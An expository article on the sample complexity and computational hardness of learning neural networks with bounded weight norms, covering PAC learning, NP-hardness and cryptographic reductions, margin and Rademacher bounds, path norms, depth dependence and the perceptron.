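# Learning neural networks with bounded norm: what margins guarantee and what computation allows

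## Samples, running time, norms and margins

A neural network is a function built from many simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training chooses the weights so that the network agrees with a set of labelled examples, in the hope that it will also label new inputs correctly. Learning theory studies when this hope is reasonable, and how many examples and how much computing time learning requires. For neural networks, learning may require few examples but a lot of computing time. If the weights are small in total and the network separates the two kinds of example by a wide margin, a modest number of examples is enough, even for a network with millions of units. But this guarantee applies only once such a network has been found. For many kinds of network, nobody knows a fast way to find one, and for some there is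 strong evidence that no fast way exists.

### Two costs of learning

The usual framework for both costs is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 and Servedio (2025) sets out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. An unknown probability distribution produces inputs, and an unknown rule from a known class $C$ labels each one positive or negative. A learner receives $m$ labelled examples and outputs a predictor, called the hypothesis. For every distribution and every rule in the class, the hypothesis must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, err on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs from the same distribution. The sample complexity is the number of examples $m$ needed to achieve this. A learner is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the input dimension $d$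 and with $1/\varepsilon$. The hypothesis must also be quick to evaluate, since otherwise a learner could defer all its computation to prediction time.

For a finite class, a short calculation settles the sample complexity. Suppose the learner picks any member of $C$ that agrees with all $m$ examples. A member whose true error exceeds $\varepsilon$ agrees with all of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|C|$ such members, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|C|e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which falls to $\delta$ once

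$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|C| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

There are $3^{100}$ rules of the form "$x_3$ is on, $x_{17}$ is off and $x_{40}$ is on" over 100 on/off variables, because each variable can appear as it is, appear negated or be absent. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, about 11,450 examples are enough.

Choosing the member of the class with the fewest errors on the examples is called empirical risk minimisation. As Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, the naive method is to try every hypothesis, which here means about $5 \times 10^{47}$ of them. A faster method for this class starts with the conjunction (AND) of all 200 literals (the variables and their negations) and, for each positive example, removes the literals that are false on it. The remaining conjunction fits the data. Richer classes may have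 no such shortcut, even though the bound on $m$ still applies. Even the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size needs only polynomially many examples. Networks with real-valued weights form infinite classes, so another measure of size has to replace $\ln|C|$. For networks with small weights, that measure can depend on the size of the weights instead of their number.

### Units, norms and margins

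The simplest unit is a halfspace, a classifier that answers by which side of a hyperplane the input lies on: $\text{sign}(w \cdot x - b)$, where $w$ is the vector of weights and $b$ a threshold. A ReLU unit (rectified linear unit) computes $\max(0, w \cdot x)$, so it outputs the weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise. A two-layer network combines $k$ hidden units,

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x),$$

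where $\sigma$ is the ReLU or the sign function, and classifies by the sign of $f(x)$. Intersections of halfspaces, the regions where $k$ linear tests all succeed, are a special case. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes such a region as a two-layer network by adding up the $k$ outputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and subtracting $k-1$. The total is $1$ if every test succeeds and at most $-1$ if any fails.

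A norm is a formula for the size of a weight vector. For $w = (3, 4)$ the Euclidean or $\ell_2$ norm is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$ and the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values, is 7. A norm bound $B$ is a limit on whichever formula one has chosen. The margin concerns how decisively a predictor is right. Use $w = (3,4)$ as a halfspace with no threshold on three inputs of length 1:

| Input | Label | Score with $w = (3,4)$ | Score with $w = (30,40)$ |
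|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | + | 5 | 50 |
| (1, 0) | + | 3 | 30 |
| (0, −1) | − | −4 | −40 |

Both weight vectors define the same classifier. The smallest correct score rises from 3 to 30, but the norm rises from 5 to 50, so their ratio stays at 0.6, which is the distance from the nearest point to the dividing line. Scores are therefore comparable only after dividing by the norm, and the margin $\gamma$ is the smallest score after this division. We can also shrink the weights to $(1, 4/3)$, which makes the smallest score exactly 1 and the norm $5/3 \approx 1.67$. Theorems use both conventions, and the ratio of norm to margin, $B/\gamma$, is the same in each.

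In a two-layer ReLU network, rescaling a unit's weights can change some measures of their norm without changing the function. A unit with incoming weights $(3, 0)$ and outgoing weight 1 computes the same function as one with incoming weights $(0.5, 0)$ and outgoing weight 6. The sum of squared weights is 10 for the first and 36.25 for the second, while the product of the outgoing weight and the incoming norm is 3 for both. So a claim about "small-norm networks" is ambiguous unless it gives the formula for the norm. The incoming norm of a hidden halfspace has no effect on its output, and the useful quantity there is the distance of the inputs from each hyperplane.

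### What the learner may output

Learning is realizable if some member of the class fits the data perfectly. Agnostic learning drops this assumption and requires the learner to come within $\varepsilon$ of the error of the best member. The agnostic case can be much harder. In the realizable case, each labelled example of a halfspace is a linear inequality in the unknown weights, and linear programming solves the system in polynomial time. In the agnostic case, according to a 2006 theorem by Feldman and colleagues that Servedio cites, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a halfspace that is right on 51% of the data, even when some halfspace is right on 99% of it.

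That theorem covers only proper learners, which must output a member of the class they are learning. An improper learner may output any predictor it can evaluate efficiently. The textbook example of the gap between proper and improper learning is the class of three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formulas, each of which is an OR of three ANDs of literals. In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988), Pitt and Valiant proved that no polynomial-time algorithm properly learns these formulas unless RP = NP. Few researchers believe this equality, which would mean that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

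The proof turns a graph-colouring problem into a set of examples. The problem is to decide whether each of a graph's $d$ vertices can be coloured red, blue or green so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. It is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of NP. Each vertex $i$ gives a positive example with a 0 in position $i$ and 1s elsewhere. Each edge between $i$ and $j$ gives a negative example with 0s in positions $i$ and $j$ and 1s elsewhere.

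If a valid colouring exists, let the red term be the AND of all variables whose vertices are not red, and build the blue and green terms likewise. The example for a red vertex satisfies the red term, because its only 0 is at a variable that the term leaves out. The example for an edge could satisfy the red term only if both ends were red, which a valid colouring rules out. For a triangle this gives $(x_2 \wedge x_3) \vee (x_1 \wedge x_3) \vee (x_1 \wedge x_2)$, which is true on 011, 101 and 110 and false on 001, 010 and 100. Conversely, any three-term formula that fits the examples yields a valid colouring. Suppose a proper learner runs on the uniform distribution over these examples, with $\varepsilon$ smaller than one over their number. A single mistake would exceed the allowed error, so with high probability the learner finds a fitting formula exactly when the graph has a valid colouring.

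An improper learner escapes by multiplying the formula out:

$$T_1 \vee T_2 \vee T_3 = \bigwedge_{\ell_1 \in T_1,\ \ell_2 \in T_2,\ \ell_3 \in T_3} (\ell_1 \vee \ell_2 \vee \ell_3).$$

The right-hand side is an AND of clauses with three literals each, and there are at most $(2d)^3$ such clauses. Treating every possible clause as a new variable turns the target into a plain conjunction, which the striking-out procedure learns in polynomial time. The learner gains this speed by using more examples. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the counting bound gives about 33,000 examples for three-term formulas and about 555 million for the larger class. Both bounds are polynomial in $d$, though the second is crude.

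Also in 1988, Blum and Rivest proved a result of this kind for neural networks in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*. Their network has binary inputs, two hidden threshold units and one threshold output unit. Given a number of labelled examples proportional to the number of inputs, it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights fits them all. The reduction is from set splitting, the problem of deciding whether a finite set can be divided into two parts so that no subset on a given list lies entirely in one part. Blum and Rivest place a positive point at the origin, a negative point one step along each axis, and a positive point for each listed subset. Two hyperplanes that separate the negative points from the positive ones then correspond to the two parts. Six further points in three extra dimensions force the output unit to act as an AND.

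The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that typical training sets are hard to fit. It also applies only to a fixed architecture. Blum and Rivest note that a different network or input encoding might make the same data easy to fit. For example, when the output unit computes an exclusive-or, fitting the network is still NP-complete (if inputs may take three values), but a single threshold unit over the inputs and their pairwise products can classify any data that the network can, and linear programming finds its weights. Blum and Rivest left open the case of smooth activation functions. The theorem also doesn't settle whether fitting stays hard when the margin is large, because the hyperplanes in the proof have weights as large as $d$ and a threshold of one half, so some points lie extremely close to them when $d$ is large.

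### Evidence that learning is hard

If P equalled NP, empirical risk minimisation would be efficient for nearly every class of interest, as Pitt and Valiant observed. A proof that no efficient algorithm of any kind can learn such a class must therefore assume at least that P ≠ NP. These proofs differ a good deal in how much more they assume.

NP-hardness is the most trusted basis for hardness results, but it mostly yields results against proper learners. For improper learning, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that a proof of hardness from NP-hardness by the standard kinds of reduction would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that most theorists believe to be infinite. Blanc and colleagues avoided this barrier by also limiting the data. They constructed a class that can be learned in linear time from a linear number of examples, but that no polynomial-time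 learner can learn from logarithmically many if RP ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a stronger assumption, that 3-SAT (deciding whether some assignment satisfies a formula made of three-literal clauses) takes time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and a parallel proof from OpenAI established that ETH is false.

Most hardness results for improper learning rely on problems that seem hard on average, and lattice problems are among the best studied of these. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of some basis vectors, and the assumption is that approximating its shortest nonzero vector takes more than polynomial time in the dimension. Learning with errors (LWE), a related problem, is the task of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides have small random errors.

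Other results rely on random logical formulas with many more clauses than variables. Such a formula almost certainly has no satisfying assignment, and the results assume that no efficient algorithm can tell these formulas from satisfiable ones. This connects to learning because a learner can distinguish properly labelled data, on which it succeeds, from randomly labelled data, on which no learner can succeed. Servedio recounts that Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz proposed a strong version of the assumption in 2014, and that Allen and colleagues refuted it soon afterwards with an efficient algorithm. Later work recovered many of the conclusions from weaker assumptions. One substitute is the assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell the output of a local pseudorandom generator from truly random bits. Such a generator stretches a short random string into a longer one, with each output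 bit depending on only a constant number of input bits.

Statistical query lower bounds need no unproved assumption because they apply only to a restricted kind of learner. A statistical query learner submits a yes-or-no property of labelled examples, such as "$x_3 = 1$ and the label is positive", along with a tolerance $\tau$. It receives the probability of that property to within $\tau$ and never sees individual examples. For such learners, one can prove that certain classes require a huge number of queries or a minute tolerance. Other algorithms may do better. Kearns, who introduced the model, proved that no statistical query learner can efficiently learn parity functions, which indicate whether the number of 1s among some hidden subset of the bits is odd, but Gaussian elimination learns them easily from individual noiseless examples.

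### From secure encryption to unlearnable classes

The main way to prove hardness for improper learners comes from a paper by Kearns and Valiant. It needs only the idea of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. In a textbook version of the RSA scheme, the public key is a number $N = pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are secret primes that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, and the encryption of $x$ is $x^3 \bmod N$. With $p = 5$ and $q = 11$, $N$ is 55 and the message 2 is encrypted as 8. Anyone who knows the primes can compute the secret exponent $(2 \cdot 4 \cdot 10 + 1)/3 = 27$ and decrypt the message by computing $8^{27} \bmod 55 = 2$.

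An eavesdropper does not know the primes but can still encrypt. She picks the message 2, computes 8, and records the pair (8, 2). This is a labelled example of the decryption function: the input is a ciphertext and the label is the message behind it. She can make as many of these as she likes. Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn a class containing the decryption function for every key. She would run it on her examples and obtain a predictor that decrypts fresh ciphertexts, and the scheme would not be secure. It makes no difference whether that predictor resembles the true decryption function, so the argument rules out improper learners as well as proper ones. (The formal version has the learner predict one bit of the message.)

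The obstacle is finding a rule that fits the data, not getting enough data. A scheme with 2,048-bit keys has at most $2^{2048}$ decryption rules for a given bit, so by the counting bound, about 142,000 examples are enough to ensure with 99% confidence that any of these rules that fits them is at least 99% accurate.

A simpler decryption function gives a hardness result for a simpler class. Kearns and Valiant therefore moved part of the computation into the input by supplying $y^2, y^4, y^8$ and so on, all modulo $N$, alongside the ciphertext $y$. An eavesdropper can compute these powers unaided, so supplying them does not make the scheme less secure. Decryption then only requires multiplying together the right subset of the supplied numbers, which a much shallower circuit can do.

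Zhao cautions that the hard inputs are encryptions of random messages, which look nothing like natural images or text. The argument shows that no efficient algorithm learns the class under every distribution, but an algorithm that exploits the structure of real data could still succeed. For the argument to apply to networks of bounded norm, one must also write the decryption function as a network whose norm is small compared with its margin, which is a much tighter requirement than polynomial size.

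## How bounding the norm bounds the data needed

For infinite classes, such as networks with real-valued weights, the classical replacement for $\ln|C|$ in the counting bound is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks it grows with the number of weights $W$. *Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Rakhlin, 2019) gives a bound of order $WL\log W$ for $L$ layers. When this bound exceeds the number of examples, the resulting guarantee is vacuous, meaning that it permits an error rate of 100%. Constants aside, a two-layer network with a million weights would need about 28 million examples for a non-vacuous guarantee, yet networks often do well with fewer examples than weights.

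Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, offered the explanation that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. The VC dimension depends only on the sign of the output, whereas training usually pushes the output itself towards $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose a network's average squared error on such targets is 0.04. An output that has the wrong sign, or lies within 0.5 of zero, has a squared error of at least 0.25, so at most $0.04/0.25 = 16\%$ of the examples can have such outputs. The network classifies the rest correctly with a margin of at least 0.5.

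To exploit this, one counts only the labellings that a class can produce with a margin. The largest number of points that it can label in every way with margin $\gamma$ is its fat-shattering dimension at scale $\gamma$. A two-layer network with unlimited units has infinite VC dimension. But if the absolute weights entering each unit sum to at most $B$, its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. In the 1996 conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, Bartlett bounded the error of such a network by the fraction of training examples that fall short of the margin, plus a term of order

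$$(cB)^{L(L+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{m}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The number of units does not appear. Depth, however, is very expensive: the exponent is 3 for two layers and 55 for ten.

### The margin bound for a linear predictor

Later work mostly replaces the fat-shattering dimension with Rademacher complexity, which is easier to compute. Give each example $x_i$ a random sign $s_i$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and ask how well the best member of a class $F$ matches the signs:

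$$\mathfrak{R}_m(F) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m s_i f(x_i)\right].$$

A class with a single function scores 0, because a fixed function cannot adapt to the signs. A class that can produce every pattern of $\pm 1$ on the sample scores 1.

The link to the error rate runs through a "ramp" loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer with margin at least $\gamma$, and falls in a straight line in between. It is never smaller than the true error and never larger than the margin error, the fraction of examples with margin below $\gamma$. A standard lemma, which Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, take as their starting point, bounds the average ramp loss on new data by its average on the sample, plus twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses, plus $3\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$. The ramp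 has slope at most $1/\gamma$, and applying a function of that slope multiplies Rademacher complexity by at most $1/\gamma$. (Multiplying by the labels changes nothing, since a random sign times a label is still a random sign.)

It remains to compute the complexity of linear predictors $w \cdot x$ with $\|w\|_2 \le B$ on inputs of Euclidean length at most $r$. The best $w$ for a given set of signs points in the direction of $\sum_i s_i x_i$, so

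$$\sup_{\|w\|_2 \le B}\ w \cdot \sum_i s_i x_i = B\,\Big\|\sum_i s_i x_i\Big\|_2 .$$

The vector on the right is the end point of a random walk with $m$ steps of length at most $r$. In its expected squared length the cross terms $s_i s_j\, x_i \cdot x_j$ average to zero, which leaves $\sum_i \|x_i\|_2^2 \le mr^2$. The expected length is therefore at most $r\sqrt{m}$, and dividing by $m$ gives $\mathfrak{R}_m \le Br/\sqrt{m}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, every such predictor satisfies

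$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{margin error} + \frac{2Br}{\gamma\sqrt{m}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With $B = r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and 40,000 examples, the middle term is 0.1 and the last term is 0.023. A predictor that correctly classifies all 40,000 with margin at least 0.1 therefore errs on at most 12.3% of new inputs, regardless of the inputs' dimension.

If $B$ instead limits the $\ell_1$ norm of $w$ and $r$ limits the size of each input coordinate, the best $w$ puts all its weight on the one coordinate that best matches the signs. The complexity then depends on the maximum of $d$ random sums, which grows with $d$ only as $\sqrt{\ln d}$. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, use the bound $2Br\sqrt{\ln(2d)/m}$.

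### Adding layers

Neyshabur and colleagues extend the linear bound to ReLU networks one layer at a time. Suppose the weights entering each unit of layer $l$ have $\ell_1$ norm at most $B_l$. The output unit matches a set of random signs best when all of its weight, $B_L$, is on the single hidden unit that matches them best. Before its ReLU, every hidden unit already belongs to the class of networks with $L-1$ layers, so extra width does not increase the bound. Applying the ReLU at most doubles the complexity, so the complexity of $L$ layers is at most $2B_L$ times that of $L-1$ layers. Repeating this step down to the first layer bounds the network's complexity by that of a linear predictor times $2^{L-1} B_2 \cdots B_L$.

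The general theorem covers a family of norms with two parameters. Take the $\ell_p$ norm of the weights entering each unit, then the $\ell_q$ norm of these numbers across the units of a layer, and multiply over the layers:

$$B = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \|W_l\|_{p,q}, \qquad \|W\|_{p,q} = \Big(\sum_j \Big(\sum_i |W_{ji}|^p\Big)^{q/p}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

Here $W_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$ to unit $j$. Setting $q = \infty$ takes the largest norm of any unit, and $p = q = 2$ gives the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. For $1 \le p \le 2$ and $k$ units per layer,

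$$\mathfrak{R}_m \;\le\; B\left(2\,k^{[1 - 1/p - 1/q]_+}\right)^{L-1}\sqrt{\frac{\min\{p^*, 4\ln(2d)\}\,\max_i \|x_i\|_{p^*}^2}{m}},$$

where $[z]_+$ means $\max(0,z)$ and $1/p + 1/p^* = 1$. The width $k$ disappears exactly when $1/p + 1/q \ge 1$.

A simple manipulation shows where that condition comes from. Replace every unit in the last hidden layer with $c$ identical copies and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. The network computes the same function as before. The $\ell_q$ norm across the hidden layer grows by a factor of $c^{1/q}$, while the $\ell_p$ norm of the outgoing weights shrinks by $c^{1-1/p}$, so the product $B$ changes by a factor of $c^{1/p+1/q-1}$. For 10,000 copies:

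| Norm | $p$ | $q$ | Effect on $B$ of 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-unit $\ell_1$ | 1 | ∞ | none |
| Frobenius | 2 | 2 | none |
| Sum of all absolute weights | 1 | 1 | 10,000 times larger |
| Per-unit $\ell_2$ | 2 | ∞ | 100 times smaller |

Under per-unit $\ell_2$, then, duplicating units can make any network's norm arbitrarily small. Neyshabur and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound on capacity for networks of three or more layers. They start with a network that has one hidden unit per data point. Each unit responds only to its own point, and its output weight is that point's label, $+1$ or $-1$. This network fits any labelling with margin 1. Copying units then drives the norm towards zero whenever $1/p + 1/q < 1$. Given enough width, networks of arbitrarily small norm can fit any labels on any number of points, so their capacity is infinite and bounding the norm does not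 bound the data needed.

When $1/p + 1/q \ge 1$, the same construction leaves a gap between the lower and upper bounds on the number of examples needed. Under per-unit $\ell_1$, it fits all labellings of $m$ points with a norm of about $m\log_2 m$, so the number of examples must grow almost in proportion to $B$, while the upper bound grows as $B^2$. Neyshabur and colleagues suspected that their upper bound was loose, and that improving it would take more than a better estimate of Rademacher complexity.

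### Path norm, and an example

The product of per-unit norms can change when a ReLU unit's weights are rescaled. Path regularisation instead uses the path norm, which rescaling leaves unchanged. The path norm is the sum, over every route from an input to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along that route. Suppose one hidden unit has incoming weights $(3, -1)$ and outgoing weight 2, and another has incoming weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ and outgoing weight 1. The four routes contribute 6, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, so the path norm is 9. The per-unit $\ell_1$ product is 12, because the largest incoming norm is 4 and the outgoing weights sum to 3. Rescaling the first unit to incoming weights $(0.75, -0.25)$ and outgoing weight 8 brings the product down to 9 as well. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that this always works in layered networks, so the smallest per-unit product that can represent a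 function equals its smallest path norm. A unit with large incoming weights but negligible outgoing ones adds almost nothing to the path norm, as one would want.

For any network of depth $L$ with path norm at most $B$, including networks whose connections skip layers, their bound is

$$\mathfrak{R}_m \le \sqrt{\frac{4^{L-1}\,B^2 \cdot 4\ln(2d)\cdot r^2}{m}},$$

where $r$ is again the largest absolute value of any input coordinate. Take two layers, path norm 10, 1,000 input coordinates of size at most 1 and a target complexity of 0.1. Since $\ln 2000 \approx 7.601$, the bound asks for

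$$m = \frac{4 \cdot 100 \cdot 4 \cdot 7.601}{0.01} \approx 1{,}216{,}000$$

examples. A network with a thousand hidden units has about a million weights, and one with a million hidden units has about a billion. The figure of 1.2 million examples covers both.

If the network classifies every training example with margin 1, the margin bound on its error is twice the complexity plus about 0.004, so a complexity of 0.1 gives a bound of roughly 20%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 400 times as much data, about 490 million examples. These sample sizes are enough for the guarantee, but a learner may do well with far fewer.

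### What depth costs

Depth enters the 2015 bounds through the product of layer norms, which is $2^L$ if every layer has norm 2, and through an explicit factor of $2^{L-1}$, which remains even when every layer has norm 1. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises the sum of all squared weights, does not prevent the product from growing. Ten layers of Frobenius norm 2 have squared weights that sum to only 40, but the product of their norms is 1,024. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that when only such an overall sum is bounded, the number of examples needed does grow exponentially with depth. Whether the explicit factor was also necessary remained open.

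Bartlett and colleagues avoided it with covering numbers, which count how many networks it takes to approximate every network in the class. Their bound uses the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The product of these norms limits how quickly the output can change with the input. The bound multiplies this product by a correction for each layer's distance from a reference matrix, then divides by the margin. But the correction grows with depth at least as fast as $L^{3/2}$, so, ignoring constants and logarithms, a million examples give no guarantee beyond 100 layers, even when the product of spectral norms is 1.

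Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, went back to the layer-by-layer argument and changed where the factor of 2 accumulates. Instead of bounding the expected best match to the random signs directly, they bound the logarithm of the expected exponential of $\lambda$ times that match, and divide by $\lambda$. Each layer still costs a factor of 2, but now inside the logarithm:

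$$m\,\mathfrak{R}_m \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\Big(2^L\; \mathbb{E}\, e^{\lambda B \|\sum_i s_i x_i\|}\Big).$$

The layers now contribute $L\ln 2/\lambda$ in total. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks this term but inflates the contribution of the random walk, and the best compromise gives

$$\mathfrak{R}_m \le \frac{Br\left(\sqrt{2L\ln 2} + 1\right)}{\sqrt{m}}$$

for Frobenius norms. At ten layers, the old factor of $2^{L-1}$ is 512 and the new factor is 4.7. Their version for per-unit $\ell_1$ norms replaces $4^{L-1}\ln(2d)$ in the number of examples with $L + 1 + \ln d$. Using the numbers from the example above (norm 10, 1,000 inputs, target complexity 0.1):

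| Layers | With the factor $4^{L-1}$ | With $L + 1 + \ln d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 million | 396,000 |
| 5 | 78 million | 516,000 |
| 10 | 80 billion | 716,000 |

Golowich and colleagues also found a bound that does not depend on depth. If the product of Frobenius norms is small and the network still computes something non-trivial, at least one weight matrix must be close to rank 1, meaning that it passes on little more than a single number. The layers after that matrix then compute a function of one variable, and the whole network is about as complex as the shallow part before that matrix. However, this bound falls as $m^{-1/4}$ instead of $m^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

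Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, removed most of the remaining dependence without giving up the faster rate. Let $\rho_l$ be the product of the first $l$ spectral norms divided by the product of the first $l$ Frobenius norms. The bound becomes

$$\mathfrak{R}_m \le \frac{15\,Br}{\sqrt{m}}\sqrt{\rho_0 + \rho_1 + \dots + \rho_{L-1}}.$$

Each $\rho_l$ is at most 1, so the bound recovers the $\sqrt{L}$ rate in the worst case. If each layer's spectral norm is half its Frobenius norm, the sum is less than 2 at any depth. Because of the constant of 15, however, Sellke's bound beats the earlier one in that example only beyond about 295 layers.

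### Lower bounds, and norms that are too weak

Bounds on the data needed must depend on the norm in some way. Two ReLU units can reproduce any linear function, because $\max(0,t) - \max(0,-t) = t$, so a class of networks is at least as complex as the linear predictors it contains. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) relies on this identity to prove a general lower bound. Golowich and colleagues showed that a bound based only on the norm of each layer must in general contain the product of those norms.

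The spectral norm alone is not enough, however. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, studied two-layer networks, with $B$ now standing for the norm of the output weights times the norm of the hidden matrix. If $B$ uses the spectral norm, ReLU networks of width $k$ can fit every labelling of a number of points of order $kB^2r^2/\gamma^2$ with margin $\gamma$, once the input dimension is large enough, so the data needed grows with the width. If $B$ uses the Frobenius norm, about $B^2r^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples bring the complexity down to $\varepsilon$ at any width. The two norms differ because a nonlinear activation can undo the cancellation between positive and negative terms that keeps the spectral norm small. For example, a $k \times k$ matrix with random entries $\pm 1/\sqrt{k}$ has a spectral norm below a constant however large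 $k$ is, but taking the absolute value of every entry raises the norm to $\sqrt{k}$. Smooth activations limit this effect, and for these Vardi and colleagues proved width-free bounds from the spectral norm alone.

Those lower bounds assume very high-dimensional inputs. For a fixed dimension $d$ and a wide network, *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* gives a weaker lower bound, of order $(Br/\gamma)\sqrt{d}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, when $Br/\gamma = 1{,}000$ and $d = 100$, this lower bound is 10,000 examples and the upper bound is a million. Vardi and colleagues left this gap open.

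Magen and Shamir (2023) showed in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* that these results depend heavily on activations acting on each unit separately. They considered functions $f(Wx)$ where $W$ has Frobenius norm at most $B$ and $f$ can mix all the units, with a limit only on how fast it changes. A number of examples that does not depend on the dimensions of $W$ is still enough, but it is exponential in $B^2/\varepsilon^2$, and they proved an almost matching lower bound. When $B/\varepsilon = 10$, a single linear predictor needs on the order of a hundred examples, while this class needs a number whose exponent is on the order of a hundred.

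They also studied the case where the norm measures the distance of $W$ from a fixed starting matrix instead of from zero. For general $f$, no size-independent bound then holds, even if the starting matrix has a very small spectral norm. They used this result to construct a convex learning problem that stochastic gradient descent solves from a limited sample, although no uniform bound over the whole class can hold. So the failure of a uniform bound does not prove that learning needs a lot of data.

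Distance from the starting point is nonetheless the natural quantity for trained networks, whose weights often move little from their random initial values. Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden units with initial weight vectors of length 1 and output weights of $1/100$. Its path norm, with the $\ell_2$ norm for each unit's incoming weights, is 100 before training has begun. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, replace it with

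$$\sum_{j=1}^k |a_j|\,\big\|w_j - w_j^{(0)}\big\|_2,$$

where $w_j^{(0)}$ is the initial weight vector of unit $j$. This starts at zero and grows only as the hidden units move. Their bound holds for any activation with limited slope. It includes a separate term for the hidden units' outputs at initialisation, and otherwise the width enters only through a logarithm. They also prove a lower bound that matches it up to a constant factor. In their experiments the resulting error guarantees were below 1 for two-layer networks with far more weights than examples, whereas for deep networks most norm-based bounds are still vacuous, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025).

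### Finding the network

All of these upper bounds hold for every network in the class at once, so they apply however the learner arrived at its weights. Golowich and colleagues point out that $B$ need not be chosen in advance, since one can train without a constraint, measure the norm afterwards and apply a slightly looser bound for that norm. But the strength of the guarantee depends on the norm and margin the learner ends up with, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) notes that theory cannot yet predict the norms of trained weights.

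Empirical risk minimisation over the class would find a network with small norm and large margin whenever one exists, but the theorems give no algorithm for it. Neyshabur and colleagues show that, under certain complexity assumptions, learning in time polynomial in the norm is impossible even for two layers. This is despite the class being convex under per-unit $\ell_1$ norms when width is unlimited, since one can place two networks side by side and average their outputs without exceeding the norm bound. Convex problems are often tractable, and a natural method here would build the network one unit at a time, each time adding the unit that best fits the remaining error. But they observe that finding the single ReLU unit that best fits a given set of targets is already a hard problem.

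## A single neuron with bounded weights

Whether a single neuron is hard to fit depends on the labels. If some halfspace classifies every example correctly with margin $\gamma$, the perceptron algorithm from 1958 finds a separating halfspace in time polynomial in the dimension $d$, the number of examples and $1/\gamma$. If an adversary may change even a few labels, every known algorithm that gets within a constant factor of the best halfspace's error takes time exponential in $1/\gamma$. The exponent depends on whether the learner must output a halfspace.

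### The perceptron

Suppose the inputs are scaled to have length at most 1, and some weight vector $w^*$ of length 1 satisfies $y\,(w^* \cdot x) \ge \gamma$ for every example $(x, y)$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Rosenblatt's perceptron starts at $w = 0$ and goes through the examples in turn. It makes a mistake when $y\,(w \cdot x) \le 0$, in which case it replaces $w$ with $w + yx$. Otherwise it leaves $w$ unchanged.

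Each mistake increases $w \cdot w^*$ by $y\,(x \cdot w^*)$, which is at least $\gamma$, so after $M$ mistakes $w \cdot w^*$ is at least $M\gamma$. The vector itself grows more slowly:

$$\|w + yx\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + 2y\,(w \cdot x) + \|x\|^2 \le \|w\|^2 + 1,$$

because the middle term is never positive on a mistake. After $M$ mistakes the length of $w$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{M}$. Since $w^*$ has length 1, $w \cdot w^*$ cannot exceed the length of $w$, and

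$$M\gamma \le w \cdot w^* \le \|w\| \le \sqrt{M}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le \frac{1}{\gamma^2}.$$

At margin 0.1 the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many coordinates the inputs have. For the three inputs in the first section's table, where the margin is 0.6, the bound allows two mistakes. The perceptron makes only one, on the first input, which moves its weights from zero to $(0.6, 0.8)$. It then classifies all three inputs correctly.

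A pass over $m$ examples takes about $md$ operations, and every pass except the last contains a mistake, so the total is at most about $md/\gamma^2$. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 coordinates and margin 0.1, the bound is about a billion operations.

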